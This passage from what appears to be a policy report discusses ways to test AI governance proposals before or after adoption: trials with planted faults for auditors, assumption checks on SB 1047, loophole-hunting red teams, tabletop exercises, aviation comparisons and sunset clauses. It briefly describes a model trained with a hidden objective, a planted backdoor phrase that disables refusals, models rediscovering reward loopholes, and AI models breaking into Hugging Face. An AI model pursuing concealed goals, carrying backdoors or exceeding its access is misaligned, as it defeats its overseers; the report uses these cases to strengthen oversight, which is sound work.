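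| Draw lots among | What differs | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Whether the company or the regulator chooses the auditor | Serious faults in the report |
| Auditors | Two weeks of access to the system or six | Known faults that they find |
| Deployments | Whether bank staff must review the software's refusals of loans | Wrong refusals that reach customers |
| Users | Whether a chatbot shows a warning with medical advice | People who follow wrong advice |
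| Reporting forms | One page or ten | Test incidents that staff report correctly |

Several of these trials could reach 430 cases quickly, since a bank may receive that many loan applications in a day. Each would test only some details of the rule rather than the whole rule, but officials have to settle those details anyway. The results may also carry over poorly to other kinds of AI. An auditor who does well on loan software may struggle with a model that can write its own code.

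### Planting faults

Audits can be tested without waiting for accidents, by giving auditors systems with known faults. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested airport security this way. In 2015, its undercover testers got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Four teams are too few to prove that the extra access made the difference, but the result is a reason to test whether it did.

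A cheap trial of an audit mandate could use the same idea. Engineers would plant faults in copies of a few existing systems. A secret phrase might switch off a chatbot's refusals, a hiring tool might mark down older applicants, or a safety report might give test scores from a different version of the model. Some copies should have no planted faults, because an auditor who reports problems everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. The auditors shouldn't know how many faults there are or which copies have them.

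Suppose ten teams each audit two systems with four planted faults apiece, which gives 80 chances to find a fault. If the teams find about half of the faults, and results from the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the estimate of the share that audits find is accurate to within about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish audits that find most faults from audits that find few, which an official would want to know before deciding whether to require audits.

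Comparing two kinds of audit takes more teams. If teams find 40% of faults with two weeks of access and 60% with six, detecting the difference takes 94 chances to find a fault in each group by the formula, or about 160 after allowing for the correlation. With eight faults for each team, that is 20 teams in each group. If there aren't 40 qualified teams, each team could audit one system under each condition, which removes differences in skill between teams from the comparison.

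The result would measure efficacy rather than the mandate's effectiveness, which also depends on whether companies fix what the auditors report. The measured efficacy could be too high if the organisers planted only faults that were easy to imagine.

### What small trials miss

Selection bias affects small trials as well as surveys. The start-ups in Open Loop chose to join, and companies choose whether to enter a sandbox. The trials in Gujarat and California largely avoided this bias because the plants and workplaces were already subject to the law.

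People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. An auditor who has heard about the planted faults will search harder than one whose client is paying for a clean report. Organisers can reduce this effect by slipping test systems into auditors' ordinary work, as the airport testers did with their fake weapons, provided the auditors agreed beforehand to occasional tests. If a trial will decide whether an expensive rule becomes law, companies have an incentive to comply slowly and clumsily, because doing so may help to defeat the rule.

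A four-week trial is too short to show how companies would learn to avoid a rule. New York City employers had months to get legal advice on which hiring tools the city's law covered. Companies in a trial also have no reason to look for loopholes, because nobody enforces the draft rule. A short trial can also overstate the cost of complying, because a company's first assessment takes longer than its tenth.

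A small trial may go better than a national rule would because it can use the best people available. Twenty excellent audit teams might find most of the planted faults, but if a law creates demand for 500 teams, many will consist of beginners. Officials could include some inexperienced teams in the trial to see how well they do.

Rare harms are the hardest to study. If a harm affects one deployment in 10,000, a trial with 430 deployments in each group has about an 8% chance of including even one case. Even if a harm doesn't occur in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the usual 95% standard. After 430 deployments without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or one in 143. That would be alarming if the accident were serious and the product had a million users.

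## Testing a proposal when no trial is possible

Officials can't run a useful trial of an AI proposal that is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, or of one that would bind only a handful of developers. They can still look for ways such a proposal would fail. Five methods let them do this with fairly modest resources, though all five are better at exposing a bad proposal than at confirming a good one.

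### What a bill takes for granted

Every proposal depends on assumptions. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find them. The team, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked four questions about each of five American proposals: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then checked how the answers fit together. For example, a proposal that relies on outside auditors to test models assumes that capable auditors exist.

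One of the five was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The first column below follows the CSET analysis, and the others show whether anyone could check each assumption today.

| SB 1047 assumed that... | Checkable now? | How |
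|---|---|---|
| developers can completely shut down a model | Yes, for copies they run | A timed drill |
| computing providers can cut off a customer | Yes | A drill with a test customer |
| enough capable outside auditors exist | Yes | Count them and give them systems with planted faults |
| developers can prevent the theft of a model | Partly | Hire attackers, though a failed attack proves little |
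| training compute shows which models need rules | Partly | Compare it with existing models' results on tests of dangerous capabilities |
| investigators can trace harm to a particular model | Partly | Give them unlabelled outputs from several models |
| the precautions would prevent catastrophes | No | There is no record to compare |

Only SB 1047, of the five proposals, assumed that "kill switches" exist, an assumption that a few days of drills could have tested before the vote. Several proposals rely on monitoring, security and root-cause analysis, which Narayanan and colleagues report are not fully developed for AI. They also cite research that found auditors lacked independence and worked to poorly defined standards.

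California's later law, SB 53, does not require outside audits or kill switches, according to Built In's *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* But Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so its officials have about a year to find out whether there are enough auditors to do them.

Officials with little time should first test the assumptions that several proposals share. Four of the five proposals assumed that enough auditors would be available, and all five assumed that developers, users and governments could share information. If either is missing, creating it would help whichever proposal becomes law.

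A false assumption can make a proposal fail as written, but confirming every assumption on a list doesn't show that the proposal would work, because the analyst may have missed an important one. It is also often unclear when an assumption has to hold. The proposals rarely said in what order things should happen, so "auditors exist" might mean today or in five years.

### Paying people to evade a rule

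The Center for Democracy & Technology found the gap in New York's hiring rules by working out how an employer would evade them. Officials could pay people to look for gaps in a draft in the same way, with a bonus for each way they find to comply on paper without changing what an organization does. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) borrows the idea of red teams from computer security and applies this approach to the EU AI Act. AI models may be able to help, since those in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) rediscovered loopholes that real institutions had already closed. Human experts would still have to check what a model proposes.

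An official also needs to know how much the team missed. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), lawyers tested AI models by planting flaws in existing legislation, and each puzzle usually took the lawyers three to ten hours to make. The same method works on human testers. A team that finds only four of ten planted flaws has probably missed many real ones.

Officials can also hire two teams that don't talk to each other. If team A finds a loopholes, team B finds b, and c of them appear on both lists, then:

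estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose team A finds 12 loopholes in a proposal, team B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Team B found half of team A's loopholes, so it probably found about half of all the loopholes, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4. The number left is likely to be higher, because both teams will spot the obvious loopholes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

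If checking confirms a loophole, the draft doesn't cover everyone it was meant to cover. That doesn't show how many firms would use the loophole, and New York still doesn't know how many use its own. Officials can also overreact, closing a loophole that is unlikely to be used with wording so broad that it catches firms that cause no harm.

### A crisis on paper

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play roles in an invented crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed the exercises together. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

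The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a developer that the state had funded and publicly backed. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second of two turns, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that didn't help them with the competitor's model, which was already on other people's computers.

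The players had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and relied on the developer's account. They couldn't decide what to protect first because they lacked a baseline review of how exposed their infrastructure was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

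A country whose plan assumes that ministers will recognise an AI emergency when they see one should take these results seriously. The exercises are much weaker evidence about what a real cabinet would do. The organisers decided that the state had backed the developer and that nobody could evaluate the model independently, so the scenario itself created some of the difficulties. The players also faced no voters and had no money at stake. Since everyone played a minister, the exercises could not show how a developer would react to a new rule. Testing that would require a rival team with its own goals.

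Repeating a game doesn't make it a forecast, because even if every group made the same choice, they might all be responding to the same feature of the script. RAND's Girven describes 52 sessions based on nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

Exercises become more useful when organisers measure how teams perform and then run another exercise. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes timing how long teams take to assess an incident and how long an intruder goes unnoticed, then using the results to revise the response plan. SecurityWeek reported that after an exercise with AI companies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA planned to write the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.

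Simulations that aim to predict need to be tested for accuracy. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) presents a test built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Language models see only evidence from before each decision, then predict whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or hurt them. Researchers can compare these predictions with official outcomes and experts' assessments. But a model that scored well on this test might still be unable to predict whether a policy would prevent accidents.

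### Borrowing evidence from aviation

People who want AI companies to report incidents often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, and within a year it had handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

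Flying has become far safer since then, but aviation is a suspicious choice of comparison because people already know that. Suppose 20 industries set up reporting schemes and accidents then fell in eight of them. An advocate could truthfully cite five successes and an opponent five failures. Researchers should therefore write down their measure of success and their rule for choosing cases before looking at any results. The rule might be "every national reporting scheme since 1970 in an industry where one accident can kill many people". Researchers may already know aviation's record, but the rule will also bring in schemes whose results they don't know.

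Industries always differ, so the differences that matter are those that would stop a step in the measure from working. For example, an incident report prevents accidents only if someone notices the problem, knows that it should be reported, dares to report it, and passes it to people who can use it.

| Step | Aviation | The most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Pilots often know when they have flown too low | A model can fail while its answer looks correct |
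| They know it counts | The FAA and the airlines have had decades to settle the categories | The EU's duty depends on what "serious incident" means |
| They dare to report | Reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone | The EU's AI Office receives the reports and can also seek fines |
| Others can use it | Airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports | A few rivals build different models and guard their methods |

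LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* makes the point about definitions. It argues that the reporting duty is valuable because regulators can't enforce rules against dangers they have never heard of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that failures are harder to recognise in general-purpose AI because it operates in open-ended settings, while engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most failures in advance. None of the four steps depends on whether an industry makes machines or software, so that difference matters less.

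The comparison can refute a careless claim, such as that people will report their mistakes to whoever has the power to punish them, but it can't show how many lives a reporting scheme saved. Aircraft, radar and pilot training all improved in the same decades, so crashes might have fallen a good deal without the scheme. The American scheme is voluntary and the EU's is compulsory, so European officials also need to include compulsory schemes in the comparison.

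### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and say in advance which evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from spring 2023 between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

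For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

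The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain why they still disagree.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups, or 5%. The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and the sceptics cared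 most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A study that settled one group's question might therefore not change the other group's views.

Some evidence of this kind has appeared since, such as when OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A break-in isn't the same as self-copying or avoiding shutdown, but the sceptics had said real demonstrations would sway them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether this evidence has changed their views.

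The institute's earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on research questions sound more positive. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

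The method should work better on a narrow question about a rule than on the fate of humanity in 2100. Suppose a supporter and a critic of compulsory audits agree to run a trial with planted faults. They sign a statement beforehand that the supporter will drop the proposal if auditors find fewer than 30% of the faults, and that the critic will stop calling audits useless if auditors find more than 60%. A result of 45% would not settle their disagreement, and either of them might still go back on the agreement, though the signed statement would make that embarrassing. A trial also cannot settle a disagreement about values, such as whether companies should need the state's permission to release a model.

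### How much evidence to demand

All these tests take time, and people disagree about whether governments should wait for them. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) criticises governments for adopting AI rules as an "uncontrolled experiment". None of the major frameworks includes a systematic simulation of, say, how firms would restructure to avoid a "high-risk" label, and the paper argues that simulations could answer such questions before a rule takes effect. The ITU programme entry for *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), a session by Bath Spa University, says much the same, although the session's organisers were presenting their own simulation method.

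*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also favours simulation, but argues that it is valuable for revealing side effects, not for prediction. It argues that rules should therefore include monitoring and revision after adoption. On that view, governments cannot expect a simulation to prove a rule effective before they adopt it.

The London policy institute Chatham House (2026) doubts that a lack of knowledge is holding governments back. It attributes the failure of international AI governance to politics, which make coordination nearly impossible, and urges states and companies to prepare now to act after a crisis. If that is right, better evidence won't produce an international agreement soon, but testing proposals in the meantime won't delay one either.

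Delay does more harm where a government could act immediately. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most advanced models doubles every five to ten months. At that pace, after a rule has spent a year in testing, the most advanced models will be trained with 2.3 to 5.3 times as much computing power as those it was designed for.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much a test would reveal and how much harm a delay would do. A small calculation shows how the decision to test first depends on both. Suppose a rule costs 10 and brings a benefit of 40 if it works, in any unit, and the probability that it works is 0.3. A perfect test costs 3, and officials adopt the rule only if it passes.

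| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.3 × 40 − 10 | 2 |
| Test first, with no loss from delay | 0.3 × (40 − 10) − 3 | 6 |
| Test first, with delay halving the benefit | 0.3 × (20 − 10) − 3 | 0 |

Testing first is better in the second row because officials avoid paying 10 for a useless rule seven times in ten, which saves 7 on average. In the third row, the delay loses 6 and the test costs 3, a total of 9, which is more than the 7 saved. With these numbers, testing first is better as long as the delay destroys less than a third of the benefit.

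An imperfect test is worth less than a perfect one. In the invented survey at the start of this report, experts strongly endorse 90% of measures that work and 60% of those that don't. If officials adopted the rule only after a strong endorsement, they would adopt a working rule with probability 0.27 and a useless one with probability 0.42. The expected value would be 0.27 × 40 − 0.69 × 10, or 3.9. That is 1.9 more than the expected value of adopting the rule now, so the survey is worth at most 1.9, compared with up to 7 for a perfect test, before subtracting the cost of either.

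The probability of 0.3 is a guess. In a paper on AI risk, CSET warns that a single probability can mislead because uncertainty in this area comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. An official who would say only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.6 can still use the calculation. If delay does not reduce the benefit, testing first is better than adopting now for any probability below 0.7, which covers the whole range. If delay halves the benefit, testing first is better below about 0.23 and adopting now is better above it, so the official needs a narrower estimate.

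### Rules that expire

Governments can also adopt a rule and learn from it afterwards. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Under a scheduled review, officials must assess the rule by a certain date, but it stays in force if nobody acts. The main difference is that inaction favors the rule's opponents under a sunset clause and its supporters under a review.

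Suppose the rule in the example runs for five years, with its cost and benefit spread evenly, so that each year costs 2 and brings 8 if the rule works. Officials spend 3 on an evaluation that shows after one year whether the rule works, and repeal it if it doesn't. The first year is worth 0.3 × 8 − 2, or 0.4. The other four are worth 0.3 × (32 − 8), or 7.2. After subtracting the evaluation's cost, the total is 4.6, which is better than adopting the rule permanently (2) or running a test whose delay halves the benefit (0).

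That advantage depends on how much money stopping saves. If companies must spend 6 of the 10 at the start, on new staff and equipment, the total falls to about 1.2, and officials would do better to adopt the rule without the evaluation.

An expiry date makes legislators vote again if they want to keep a rule, but it doesn't produce evidence about whether the rule works. The US Congress put an expiry date of 2005 on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It later made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the others, the last of which lapsed in 2020. Companies that dislike a rule may also comply slowly until it expires, as they might in a small trial.

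A review needs data from the first day, and the law has to specify who collects it. California's SB 53 provides for annual updates of companies' safety frameworks, quarterly summaries to regulators and compulsory incident reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls this "a continuous feedback loop". But the companies write most of that material, so a reviewer would also want some outside checks.

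When disasters are rare, five years without one is almost no evidence of whether a rule works. Legislators would do better to write into the rule measures that a review can check, such as the share of planted faults that auditors find or the minutes a developer takes to shut down a model in a drill. They can also set how poor the results must be for the rule to lapse, before anyone knows which side they will support.
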